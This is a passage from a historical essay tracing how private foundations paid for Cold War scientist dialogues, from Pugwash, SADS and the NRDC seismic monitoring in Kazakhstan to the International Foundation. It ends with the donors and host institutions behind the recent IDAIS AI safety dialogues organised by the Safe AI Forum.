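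When money was short, the contribution to the central office in London was the easiest bill to put off. The Continuing Committee required each national group to contribute, but in 1964 the Americans sent $3,900 instead of the $8,000 they had hoped to send. Feld admitted that postponing the payment would let his group "squeak through" but would mean failing in an obligation. The office's lack of tax-exempt status added to Rotblat's difficulties. The Soviet Academy contributed $3,000 in Western currency and a credit of 5,000 rubles, most of which the office could not use. Pugwash had earlier gone for years without a central office because of what Rotblat, quoted by Karnofsky, called its "uncertain financial prospects".

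Ford's support eased the problem but didn't solve it. By July 1968 the Americans could send London $20,000, more than the same accounts show them spending on travel. But in 1972 the Ford grant was about to expire, and inflation was pushing up costs. Feld described the group as "just barely solvent" and appealed to its friends for money. The six donations Rubinson lists in reply totaled $270.

### A conference that Ford liked better

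Ford turned Pugwash down in the first half of 1960, partly because it was "too political". That autumn it paid for a different Soviet-American meeting, at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire, where ten Soviet visitors and a similar group of Americans talked from 28 October to 4 November. The Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *U.S.-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960) reported that Ford covered the American participation and the costs of the meeting, the college supplied the facilities, and the organisers consulted the State Department when planning it.

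The first Dartmouth Conference was only partly a scientist dialogue. A playwright led the Soviet group, which included a composer, a film director, a radiologist and the general secretary of the Soviet Baptists. The Americans included the choreographer Agnes de Mille and the diplomat George Kennan. Arms control was one of five subjects, along with economic development and the "psychological foundations of peace".

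Jerome Wiesner also attended the Dartmouth meeting, in the last days of the election campaign that had made American Pugwash scientists too nervous to go to Moscow. The meeting was in the United States, the State Department had helped plan it, and Eaton was not involved. Ford's approval probably helped too, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the State Department's approval.

Accounts differ on who started the series. A *New York Times* editorial of 14 November 1960 thanked Ford for the money, Dartmouth president John Dickey for the premises, and *Saturday Review* editor Norman Cousins for arranging the meeting. The Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Meeting with the Russians* (1994) instead credits Shepard Stone, Ford's director of international affairs. In this version, Stone decided in 1959 that it was time to talk to the Russians and telephoned Dickey, his Dartmouth classmate.

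The editorial is better evidence because it appeared within two weeks of the meeting, while the other account appeared 34 years later in a magazine with an obvious interest in its own graduates. The later account also calls the conference the first postwar Soviet-American meeting, which at the least overlooks Pugwash. But the two accounts are compatible, since Stone could have found the money and the place while Cousins organised the conference. Both men sat on the American planning committee.

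Stone's seat on that committee gave Ford a more direct role in Dartmouth than Eaton ever had in Pugwash. A second Ford officer, Waldemar Nielsen, took part in the discussions. The Pugwash scientists had spent three years keeping their sponsor away from the agenda, but nobody at Dartmouth seems to have minded that Ford helped write the agenda there. The Kettering Foundation later replaced Ford as the series' main sponsor.

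### The larger bill for exchanges

Ford spent far more on academic exchanges between the United States and the Soviet Union than on conferences. Between 1953 and 1974 it gave almost $7 million to the Inter-University Committee, which ran the American side of the exchanges, and to its successor, IREX. The State Department gave somewhat less than $5 million over the same period, according to *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*. Ford's grants averaged about $320,000 a year, sixteen times the most it gave US Pugwash in a year.

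The government's contribution began at $10,500 in 1958–59, about four per cent of the committee's budget. It rose to 12 and then 24 per cent, and stayed at about a third until 1974. Ford's money helped the universities accept government funding without depending on it. They guarded their independence, and the exchanges needed scholars whom the Soviet authorities would not take for agents. In 1957 the committee rejected well-qualified applicants from the RAND Corporation because of RAND's ties to the government. The same ties made RAND's strategists attractive to Rabinowitch at Pugwash, which was looking for people who could get a hearing in Washington.

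By the mid-1970s Ford was withdrawing from the exchanges. The same history warned that IREX might soon depend entirely on government funds and would then "become a government instrument".

### SADS, a smaller and closer group

In 1963 the Ford Foundation began paying for a small forum where American scientists could talk to Soviet scientists alone. Some American members of Pugwash had wanted this in addition to Pugwash, which invited scientists from many countries and issued public statements, which the State Department often disliked. Richard Leghorn, a former Eisenhower adviser who had been at the Dartmouth meeting, began organising the forum at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 1961. The strategist Donald Brennan took over in 1962, and the Harvard chemist Paul Doty became chairman in 1963. The idea may well have taken shape at the 1961 Pugwash conference at Stowe, Vermont, which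 is the subject of the first folder in the project's files.

The participants called it the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, or SADS. Its formal name at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences was the Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC), according to the academy's archive guide, *RG XXI-B*. The National Academy of Sciences later set up a different committee with the same initials, the Committee on International Security and Arms Control.

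Doty's counterpart was Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and they arranged the meetings largely by cable. A session planned for January 1964 fell through, and the first took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that June. In two weeks of off-the-record talks, the participants discussed international tension, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defences. The American organisers had met at least five times in the preceding six weeks to prepare. Feld, who was still trying to raise money for air fares in those years, could not have afforded so much preparation.

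The Americans in SADS were close to their government. They held briefings in Washington before travelling to Germany and India in 1966. Frank Long, a Cornell chemist in the group, had been assistant director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and by 1971 the former deputy defence secretary Cyrus Vance was a member. They discussed arms control with a senator and corresponded with Gerald Smith, who led the American delegation to the strategic arms talks with Moscow. Some copies of their meeting records were numbered, which suggests that the group tracked who had them.

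SADS also depended on Pugwash. After the first few meetings, Soviet scientists could attend Pugwash conferences more easily, and for some years the American organisers treated these as the natural place for Soviet-American talks. When SADS met in Moscow on 30 October 1969, the Pugwash conference at Sochi had ended the day before, so many of the travellers would already have been in the country. Help also went the other way. Rubinson lists $2,000 for US Pugwash from a Ford-funded body called "International Studies of Arms Control", almost certainly SADS, and in 1968 Long wrote to Feld about asking Ford to support Pugwash.

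The Academy's guide mentions budgets, proposals and regular reports to Ford but gives no totals, so we cannot say how much more Ford spent on SADS than on Pugwash. SADS certainly got better terms. Ford extended its grant several times, and it lasted until 1975. Ford also left the committee free to change direction, which a grant for one named conference would not have allowed. When the bilateral talks with the Soviets lapsed in 1966, Doty's group turned to Indian and Japanese security, held a meeting in New Delhi and provided the initial funding for another Academy committee, on Japanese-American relations.

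The group met Soviet scientists again in Moscow in December 1967, and the meetings became fairly regular from 1969. Evangelista (2025), in *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States*, credits the meetings with contributing to some arms control initiatives. The usual example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

### Whom Ford trusted

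Ford preferred people like Doty even before SADS. After the Moscow conference of 1960, the American Pugwash committee asked Ford to pay for the Stowe meeting. Ford's representatives apparently replied that the group would first have to replace its leaders, chiefly Rabinowitch, with more "reliable" people such as Doty. The committee kept its leaders and got the money anyway, but Ford then gave its money elsewhere for several years. In 1963 it found a committee that Doty himself led.

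The story comes from a letter that Rabinowitch wrote to Feld in 1967, and he was not a neutral source, since it concerns an attempt to remove him. But it fits the sequence of grants. Ford supported SADS two years before it gave Pugwash substantial help, and by then Feld, a colleague of Wiesner's at MIT, was running the fundraising.

Ford was also working out where private money belonged in a field that the government dominated. In June 1963 its consultant Eric Stevenson wrote to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson that Ford was updating a 1960 inventory of public and private research on arms control and studying how the two kinds of research worked together (Meselson and Stevenson 1963). Ford's trustees had declared in 1962 that its funds should not merely supplement government spending. A private channel to Soviet scientists met that test because the government could not have openly paid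 for one without making it look official, though Ford chose Americans whom officials already knew.

### Bundy in and out of government

McGeorge Bundy, a former dean of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, showed little enthusiasm for unofficial talks as national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. Under Kennedy, he opposed proposals for such contacts from Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the atomic bomb project and then campaigned against the arms race. By September 1960, Szilard had already exchanged letters with Khrushchev and Topchiev. He told William Foster, who later headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that others would make the practical arrangements for the informal discussions he had in mind (Szilard (1960) enclosed Topchiev's letter with his own reply).

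Evangelista contrasts this with Bundy's later generosity towards "more establishment scientists". The contrast is real, since Szilard was a maverick who wrote to heads of government on his own initiative, while Doty was a Harvard professor who had served on a disarmament committee at Eisenhower's invitation. But Bundy had turned Doty down too. In September 1964 Doty and Wiesner cabled him from the Pugwash conference at Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, to ask for a greeting from President Johnson. Bundy refused, replying that Pugwash would survive without the "banality" of another official blessing. A State Department official had warned him that congressional critics of Pugwash might use a greeting against Johnson in an election year.

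So Bundy's change of job matters at least as much as his taste in scientists, because at Ford he no longer had a president to protect. When he arrived, Ford had already been paying for SADS for three years and had increased its help to Pugwash. In his first annual report, Bundy announced that Ford would cut its total giving to about $200 million a year because it had been spending more than it earned. Arms control did well under him despite the cut.

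### Martinis and $4.5 million

By the early 1970s Doty and Bundy were worried that the experts who had come into arms control from the wartime weapons projects were ageing and that nobody was training their successors. The two men are said to have worked out a solution over a pitcher of martinis at a summer meeting in Aspen, Colorado, and sketched it on a napkin. Steven Miller, a long-serving member of Harvard's centre, calls the story "local lore" and told Evangelista that it "might even be true".

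Miller is more certain that Bundy then made the plan a personal priority and avoided Ford's normal procedures. Ford approached a few universities on its own initiative, so they did not have to compete for the money. Bundy did convene a panel of consultants, and in March 1973 Ford's board used their report to approve a special appropriation of $4.5 million (about $33 million in 2026 dollars) for research and teaching on arms control and international security. The appropriation was ninety times US Pugwash's target annual budget in 1963.

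Harvard received $3 million, two-thirds of the total, for a programme that Doty directed. Cornell received $400,000 over five years. MIT and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva were also among the first recipients. The economist Carl Kaysen, who had taken part in SADS conversations with Soviet visitors, later included Stanford in the same group. Stanford's money probably came a little later. Its *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation* (1977) covers the year from March 1976, so if the reports were annual, the first year began in March 1974.

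Doty and Long, who had worked together in SADS for years, were thus behind the programmes at both Harvard and Cornell. Ford could say it was backing people with a record, and few Americans had more experience than they did of talking to Soviet scientists about weapons. But a newcomer without friends in Cambridge or at Ford had no obvious way to apply. Feld had written to about thirty foundations to raise $200,000 and had mostly failed.

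Bundy had promoted the American escalation in Vietnam, but Ford under his leadership did not insist that recipients share his politics. Long founded Cornell's Peace Studies Program in 1970, and for its first research project, opponents of the war studied civilian casualties from the American air war in Indochina. They published the study in 1972, and Ford gave the programme its grant in 1973. Cornell's was the only recipient programme with "peace" in its name, a word its founders had chosen deliberately.

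Ford's annual report for 1973 described the purpose of the university grants as training experts and replenishing the field's "intellectual capital". Harvard supported eleven graduate and postdoctoral fellows in the first year, and by the second it had four directing staff and 21 research fellows. The fellows could advise governments or join a later dialogue, but the grants did not require anyone to meet a Soviet scientist.

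Doty still wanted to continue the Soviet talks, so in 1973 he sought to renew the SADS grant while setting up the Harvard programme. SADS met in Cambridge in February 1974 and twice in Moscow in 1975, the last time in August, and then the grant expired. By then Ford had lost heavily on the stock market, and its gifts to Harvard fell by $1.8 million in 1974–75, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ford's Troubles Are Harvard's Too* (1975). The losses may have contributed to the end of SADS, although the Academy's guide gives no reason for it. Ford still gave Harvard's arms control centre a permanent endowment a few years later.

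## What did Carnegie, MacArthur and other donors pay for in the 1980s?

In March 1983 President Reagan announced that he wanted a defence against missiles, soon nicknamed "Star Wars". In November the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks on medium-range missiles, and by the end of the year the two governments were holding no nuclear arms negotiations. Scientists were poorly placed to keep a dialogue going, because some American scientific bodies were boycotting exchanges over the Soviet government's treatment of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, and the Ford grant for SADS had run out eight years earlier.

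Several foundations started spending at this time. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grantmaking foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had concentrated on domestic causes since the mid-1960s. In 1983 its new president, the psychiatrist David Hamburg, launched a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War. According to the Corporation's *Carnegie Corporation and Russia* (2005), he was alarmed by how badly senior Soviet officials misunderstood American policymaking, and he thought American policy depended heavily on assumptions about Soviet ambitions. The MacArthur Foundation in Chicago followed in 1984. Smaller funders joined them, including the John Merck Fund, whose *Disarmament Grantmaking* dates the fund's first grants in the field to 1986. By then a directory of foundations interested in security was already in print.

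In *Arms Control Physics* (1989), the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel argues that this work fell to private donors partly because governments dislike paying for research on policies they have not yet adopted. The results, he says, may undermine an objection they want to use later. Von Hippel depended on such donors himself, but the Reagan administration's reaction to one of their projects supports his explanation.

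### Research first, meetings second

Carnegie spent $50 million on its Avoiding Nuclear War program between 1983 and 1990. About half went to work related to the Soviet Union, which mostly meant Americans studying the country. The largest grants paid for research and graduate training at Columbia, Stanford, the University of California, MIT and RAND.

The nuclear grants in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Annual Report 1987* (1987) add up to about $8.9 million, or some $26 million in 2026 dollars. Stanford's arms control centre received $1.35 million over three years, and RAND received $1 million over two for a study of superpower crises. Another $3.2 million went on educating the American public, through television series, press briefings and the League of Women Voters. Projects in which Americans and Soviets clearly met or worked together received about $434,000, or five per cent of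 the total. A more generous count, which includes a programme for members of Congress, a committee of behavioural scientists and an international study of nuclear winter, raises the share to 13 per cent.

A quarter of the $434,000 was for a joint project on computers in the early years of elementary school. Pugwash got $25,000 for a workshop on accidental nuclear war.

Hamburg's programme had much the same logic as Bundy's university grants of 1973. Carnegie's charter did not allow it to give money directly to Soviet institutions. In its retrospective, Carnegie acknowledged the criticism that its Soviet and Russian programmes were "top-heavy" and favoured leading American universities that were slow to treat Soviet institutions as partners. A foundation has little reason to invent such complaints about itself, so they deserve more weight than the praise in the same publication.

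Carnegie did pay for one long series of meetings for politicians, giving $300,000 in 1987 to the Aspen Institute, where the former senator Dick Clark ran three-day workshops and regular breakfasts for members of both parties. Carnegie reasoned that Congress voted on weapons, trade and alliances without any member whom colleagues recognised as a specialist on the Soviet Union. The experts at these meetings were mostly Western scholars of Soviet affairs. European parliamentarians also attended, but Soviet guests came only occasionally, so for much of the 1980s the series was closer to a seminar than to a dialogue. It eventually reached nearly 120 members of Congress.

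The Federation of American Scientists, which lobbies on arms control, wanted legislators to meet their Soviet counterparts. Its *Arms Control in Exile* (1985) estimated that sending all 325 members of Congress who had never visited the Soviet Union there, each with an aide or two, would cost $2 million to $3 million. It also described a scheme to pay for exchanges of all kinds without donors. The Soviet Union still owed $674 million for American supplies in the Second World War and had stopped paying because of a trade dispute. Under the scheme, it would resume payments of $20 million a year, half in dollars and half in rubles, and all the money would go to exchanges. The $20 million was about as much as MacArthur's whole peace programme spent in a year, but the scheme needed the consent of both governments.

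MacArthur's programme was larger than Carnegie's. Its first director was Ruth Adams, the long-serving editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, who had attended the first Pugwash conference. In seven years she helped give $133 million to 655 recipients, according to an obituary that Evangelista quotes. The average was about $200,000 per recipient, ten times what Ford had given US Pugwash in a good year, though prices had more than tripled in between.

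Adams funded universities, fellowships and individual writers, and she supported work in anthropology, sociology and literature as well as by the usual physicists and strategists. For example, the MacArthur Foundation's *Harvard Medical School, Center for Psychological Studies in the Nuclear Age* lists a $60,000 grant in 1987 for Carol Cohn's research project "Thinking like a Defense Intellectual".

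Little of Adams's $133 million total can be traced to East–West contacts. The foundation's online grant records include pages for five bodies with Soviet or international projects: the MacArthur Foundation's *Natural Resources Defense Council*, *Federation of American Scientists*, *International Foundation for the Survival and Development of Humanity*, *Institute for Peace and International Security* and *Institute For Soviet-American Relations*. Their grants for such work came to about $2 million between 1986 and 1990, or 1.5 per cent of the total. Other recipients, including Pugwash, also spent MacArthur money on meetings, but spending on these contacts would have to be more than six times as high to reach a tenth of the total. In these years MacArthur mainly funded American research.

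### Pugwash in a rich decade

Money was still tight at Pugwash despite the new funding. Its headquarters ran on a few hundred thousand dollars a year when it held its thirtieth-anniversary conference in Gmunden, Austria, in 1987, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pugwash at Thirty* (1987). The secretary-general, Martin Kaplan, took no salary and lived on his pension from the World Health Organization. The Geneva office was rent-free, and the Austrian group paid for the food and lodging of about 100 participants.

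Carnegie, MacArthur and the Albert Einstein Peace Prize Foundation gave what the same report calls "modest grants". The American group contributed $18,000 a year to the Geneva office, slightly less than it sent to London in 1968, even without adjusting for two decades of inflation. Pugwash was looking for a $3 million endowment, partly to hire an assistant for Kaplan. One official at Gmunden, who called the finances "desperate but not serious", spoke of $2 million instead.

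Pugwash still held 18 workshops and nine symposia between late 1982 and 1987, because national groups and hosts paid much of the cost. Perhaps their support made Pugwash easier for foundations to overlook. Adams knew about the organisation's needs, since she took part in the Gmunden meeting.

### The Academy committee

The National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control first met with a group from the Soviet Academy in June 1981. Marvin Goldberger, the president of the California Institute of Technology, led the Americans, and the economist Nikolai Inozemtsev led the Soviets. Early in 1983 the IBM physicist Richard Garwin and Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons at these meetings. Von Hippel thinks their discussions helped persuade the Soviet government to stop testing such weapons that August.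 In the same month Moscow presented a draft treaty at the United Nations that drew a good deal on a model Garwin had helped write with a different organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists.

The committee's funding is hard to trace, and von Hippel names no donor. Carnegie gave the National Academy $421,000 in 1987, but the money went to a different committee, set up in 1985, on how the behavioural and social sciences could help prevent nuclear war. The Soviet talks began two years before Carnegie's new programme and three years before MacArthur's, so neither programme started them.

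### The Federation and Velikhov's committee

Velikhov was an odd partner for a disarmament group because he had advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on high-technology weapons. Around 1980, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he took part in its review of a Soviet plan to put missile interceptors in orbit. The party rejected the plan as too costly and too vulnerable, so he knew the case against Star Wars before Reagan proposed it.

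In the spring of 1983 Velikhov formed the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. A group of Soviet academicians also published an open letter asking American scientists whether they now believed in missile defence. Only the Federation of American Scientists answered directly. Velikhov invited its leaders to Moscow, and four of them went in November 1983, even though the Federation had joined the boycott over Sakharov.

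The link began as an inexpensive annual exchange, in which the Federation's people lectured in Moscow and Soviet scientists lectured in the United States. About 40 people heard the Americans in April 1985. The Robert Scrivner Memorial Trust paid for that trip with help from a Prospect Hill Foundation grant. MacArthur had given the Federation $300,000 in 1984, but mainly for work on the American public's understanding of security.

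In February 1987 the two groups agreed on five years of joint research into how to verify deep cuts in nuclear weapons. The research required much more money. The W. Alton Jones Foundation, an American family foundation, offered $200,000 if a Soviet foundation gave Velikhov's committee the same amount. The Jones Foundation's director, R. Jeffrey Kelleher, knew that the committee had signed many agreements and wanted some assurance that it would carry out this one.

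In September 1987 von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, the Federation's director, asked the Soviet Peace Fund for a matching grant. The charity gave away 100 million rubles a year, which the Federation described as small contributions from the wages and wills of millions of citizens. Its director listened sympathetically and promised to put the request to the board, chaired by the former world chess champion Anatoly Karpov. That afternoon Stone and von Hippel asked a new foundation that was still being organised, and its board voted for the grant immediately. The foundation had almost no money yet and planned to pay out of its first donations, which might come from the Peace Fund.

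Velikhov chaired this new foundation, and his own committee was to receive the grant, so the vote was a weak test of Soviet commitment, but the Jones Foundation seems to have accepted it. Von Hippel lists Jones, Carnegie and an anonymous philanthropist as the donors on the American side.

About 20 American and ten Soviet analysts worked on the project. They studied how inspectors could confirm the destruction of warheads without learning their design, how to limit nuclear cruise missiles at sea and whether to ban nuclear reactors in orbit. They started a journal, *Science and Global Security*, whose first issue appeared in October 1989. One of their papers provided the theory for an experiment in July 1989, when American physicists measured the radiation from a Soviet warhead aboard a cruiser in the Black Sea.

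The Soviet participants also criticised their own government. In December 1987 Gorbachev had said that the Soviet Union could detect nuclear weapons on ships without boarding them. Two months later, at a workshop in Key West, Florida, the Soviet team brought a paper in which they found no technical basis for his claim. Topchiev's delegations could hardly have done the same under their party directives. Soviet institutions still employed these scientists, so glasnost explains most of the change.

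### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The seismic monitoring project cost far more than any of the meetings. Gorbachev had suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and wanted the Americans to follow. One of the main American arguments against a complete ban was that instruments outside the Soviet Union might miss small underground explosions. At a conference in Copenhagen that September, Velikhov hinted to von Hippel that Moscow might let an outside group install instruments inside the country.

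Several people were already working on such plans. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, proposed a private network. The Soviet foreign ministry turned him down, and he was ready to give up. Stone suggested that he try the Soviet Academy. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Cochran's proposal competed with two others, one from an international group of legislators and one from a seismologist at the US Geological Survey. The other two needed cooperation from the Reagan administration and did not get it. NRDC could commit immediately, and on 28 May it signed an agreement with the Academy for three stations around the main test site in each country.

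By mid-July American seismologists had placed about a dozen instruments in the hills of Kazakhstan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). The Soviet side built the permanent stations, and NRDC supplied the equipment and the American scientists. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated the first-year cost at $2.4 million, or about $7 million in today's money. Several donors shared the cost. The acknowledgements in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987) name MacArthur, Carnegie, the Ploughshares Fund, the W. Alton Jones Foundation, the J. M. Kaplan Fund, the Columbia Foundation and an anonymous donor.

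These are the grants to the Federation and NRDC whose size is on record:

| Year | Donor | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | MacArthur | Federation | $300,000 | Public understanding of security; "new connections" between groups |
| 1986 | MacArthur | NRDC | $200,000 | Demonstrating how to verify a test ban |
| 1987 | MacArthur | NRDC | $350,000 | Seismic monitoring |
| 1987 | Carnegie | NRDC | $250,000 | Seismic monitoring, renewing a 1986 grant |
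| 1987 | MacArthur | Federation | $200,000 | Public understanding; an international network of scientists |
| 1987 | W. Alton Jones | Federation | $200,000 | Joint research, if a Soviet foundation matched it |
| 1990 | MacArthur | NRDC | $150,000 | Joint verification programme with the Soviet Academy |

MacArthur's records list the 1986 grant twice, so the true sum may be $400,000. If it is counted once, the two foundations gave $800,000 in two years. That was far more than the four-figure budget lines of the Feld era, but only a third of NRDC's estimate for the first year. NRDC signed first and undertook to raise the money afterwards, a risk that a new dialogue without staff or reserves could not have taken. Von Hippel credits Carnegie and MacArthur with responding promptly.

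The Defense Department disliked the project. Ed Nawrocki, an aide to Assistant Secretary Richard Perle, later said "the NRDC's goals were totally the opposite of our own". Perle's office had made verification its main public objection to a test ban, and NRDC was trying to remove that objection. The administration would not let the visiting Soviet seismologists see the proposed American sites unless they also watched an American test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring device. But NRDC said other officials quietly helped it, and it offered to hand the project over to the government.

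The Soviet government also barred the Americans from recording during Soviet test explosions. But they collected background data that no Western scientist had had before, which improved estimates of the size of Soviet tests. In 1987 the stations detected a ten-ton chemical explosion 600 kilometres away. Von Hippel thinks the political effect was larger, because the project showed that the Soviet Union would accept foreign monitors on its soil before any treaty required it to.

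### A foundation with two parents

Velikhov had now seen closely how American foundations worked, and he wanted one of his own. At a forum in Moscow in February 1987, where Gorbachev addressed some 1,500 guests, Velikhov proposed an international foundation to support work on disarmament, the environment, poverty and human rights. Jerome Wiesner, the Pugwash veteran who had since advised President Kennedy, did the most to organise it on the American side.

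The International Foundation for the Survival and Development of Humanity held its first board meeting in January 1988, with Velikhov as chairman and Wiesner as vice-chairman. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gorbachev and the International Foundation* (1988), the American directors included von Hippel, the former defence secretary Robert McNamara and Susan Eisenhower, President Eisenhower's granddaughter. The Soviet directors included Sakharov, recently released from exile in Gorky, and a bishop of the Russian Orthodox Church. The day after the meeting, the directors and advisers talked with Gorbachev for three hours.

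Another director was Armand Hammer, the chairman of Occidental Petroleum, who had done business with Soviet leaders since Lenin. He was Eaton's closest counterpart in these dialogues, a rich American capitalist with friends in the Kremlin. The Federation's account says he was delighted to join the board but does not mention him giving any money. He would also have found it harder than Eaton to present the enterprise as his own, because the board was so large. The Christian Science Monitor's *Philanthropic Leaders* counted 31 members in 1989, including the chairman of Apple Computer and a Nobel laureate from Pakistan.

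The Soviet government gave the foundation a special charter that let it set up other organisations. The foundation used this power to support a human rights group that Sakharov sponsored and to create a Soviet branch of Greenpeace. SourceWatch's *International Foundation for the Survival and Development of Humanity* quotes a *New York Times* reporter who in 1988 expected the foundation to be the first on Soviet soil to operate independently of the government. Sakharov told Gorbachev that he liked this independence. However, the foundation's chairman was one of Gorbachev's advisers and by late 1989 belonged to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

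A joint funder could in principle pay scientists on both sides from one account, which Carnegie's charter forbade, but it had difficulty raising enough money. The Soviet Peace Fund and several American foundations made start-up grants, but in March 1988 the new foundation still had no large sums and was turning away unsolicited proposals. Rubles from Soviet donors would have been little use in the West, as Rotblat's office had found in the 1960s. MacArthur gave $150,000 in 1988, partly for the American office, and $800,000 in 1989 for three years of programmes and "development operations", which for American charities usually means fundraising. Ruth Adams of MacArthur was on the foundation's council of advisers, as were Hamburg and the head of Carnegie's nuclear programme, Fritz Mosher. Velikhov had wanted to build a Soviet-American counterpart to Carnegie and MacArthur, but within two years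 it was one of MacArthur's larger grantees.

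## Who pays for the AI safety dialogues?

Private donors fund IDAIS through a US nonprofit, and Chinese institutions join as partners when the scientists meet in China. There is no joint fund like the one Velikhov and Wiesner tried to build. The five grants on public record total $2,117,513. More than half came through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

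### Starting inside another charity

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk had no organisation of their own when they developed the first meeting with FAR.AI, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. They went on to co-found SAIF, which operated under FAR.AI's legal identity, with FAR.AI as its fiscal sponsor. FAR.AI had itself been incorporated for only a year by then. It explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it was a project under a different fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, for most of 2022 and incorporated that October.

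A wary foreign guest might ask where FAR.AI, as a fiscal sponsor, gets its income. It does paid consulting for companies that build advanced AI models, but limits its income from commercial AI developers to ten per cent of its yearly revenue and says it relies on philanthropy to stay independent. This current policy may be more recent than its sponsorship of SAIF.

SAIF became independent in 2024, but FAR.AI did not announce this until 1 May 2025, in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). SAIF first had to obtain its own charitable status, and then the two teams had to transfer its activities. SAIF could accept money before the transfer was complete, and one donation in 2024 went directly to it under its legal name, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute.

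The two organisations remain close. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined SAIF's board in a personal capacity, and he signed the joint statements from all four IDAIS meetings between 2023 and 2025.

### Five meetings and their hosts

The latest meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. SAIF organised it with a research group at the University of Oxford, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a report from Tsinghua AIR, the institute Ya-Qin Zhang founded at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

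| Meeting | Date | Venue | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Ditchley Park, a country house | FAR.AI, as incubator |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Berggruen Institute |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; Shanghai AI Laboratory |
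| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

Several of the partners already had someone taking part in the dialogues. HongJiang Zhang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy, signed the first statement five months before the academy became a partner. Andrew Yao, one of the four original convenors, is dean of the Qi Zhi Institute. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford group, signed the three statements before London. Pugwash also relied on its participants' own institutions and national groups for local help, because an institute whose director has attended a meeting needs less persuading than a foundation that has never heard of the series.

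The Berggruen Institute contributed its house in Venice and some publicity. An article in its magazine, Noema, presented IDAIS as a response to the rivalry between China and the West, much as Pugwash had been a response to the Cold War. Eaton had also provided a house and press coverage for Pugwash, though the scientists at IDAIS seem to have been happier with the coverage than his guests were.

### The donors

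Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gave IDAIS $500,000 in general support in 2024 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *Initiative Committee* lists the grant. On this committee, Tallinn and two of the fund's advisers discuss possible grants with two to five anonymous voters at a time, who can approve or reject each grant.

The committee looks for recipients itself and does not take applications. It gives outsiders an email address that it describes as "by-default unresponsive", though it may sometimes take inspiration from the messages. Feld, the American Pugwash fundraiser, could not have relied on written appeals to such a committee. But a dialogue that it already likes can receive half a million dollars without the months of work he put into his.

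IDAIS was a small part of Tallinn's giving. The grants on the committee's list for 2024 total roughly $16.5 million, and the dialogues received three per cent of that. The largest grant, $4 million, went to Mila, the Montreal institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, another IDAIS convenor.

Coefficient Giving contributed more than twice as much, but it is less clear what the money paid for. Under its old name, it recommended two grants to SAIF totalling $1,167,513 "to support its work on AI policy", according to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and, like Tallinn, was an early investor in the AI developer Anthropic.

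"Recommended" is meant literally, because Coefficient Giving advises donors on where to give. In a call for AI proposals, Open Philanthropy told applicants that the money might come from Good Ventures or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists, each of whom gave far less to the field than Good Ventures did. Good Ventures very probably funded the SAIF grants, since it lists them on its own site.

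The announcement gives neither the date of the two grants nor the size of each. They must fall between 2023, when SAIF began, and 2025, when Open Philanthropy changed its name. Their purpose is broad. SAIF also does research on AI governance, advises other nonprofits and runs workshops, so some of the $1.17 million may have paid for work that no Chinese scientist took part in. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum*, a page that compiles grant data, lists the grant under "Operating Expenses". If that label is right, this was core support, which could pay for salaries and rent.

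Longterm Wiki lists another $580,000 for SAIF in 2024 without naming the donor. The entry reads "General support of Safe AI Forum", and the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the same wording for most of its grants. The money may be a second gift from Tallinn, but the wording is weak evidence, so the total of $2,117,513 excludes it. Including it would raise the total to about $2.7 million.

The third donor is the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, set up by a co-founder of the computer company Hewlett-Packard and his wife. It gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, each for 12 months, according to the foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Of the donors on the list, Packard is the most like the old general-purpose foundations. It made the first grant under "Special Initiatives" and the second, half the size, under a regular heading for democracy, rights and governance.

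| Donor | Year | Sum | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | $500,000 | Not given | General support of IDAIS |
| Coefficient Giving, two grants | Between 2023 and 2025 | $1,167,513 | Not given | SAIF's work on AI policy |
| Packard | 2025 | $300,000 | 12 months | IDAIS |
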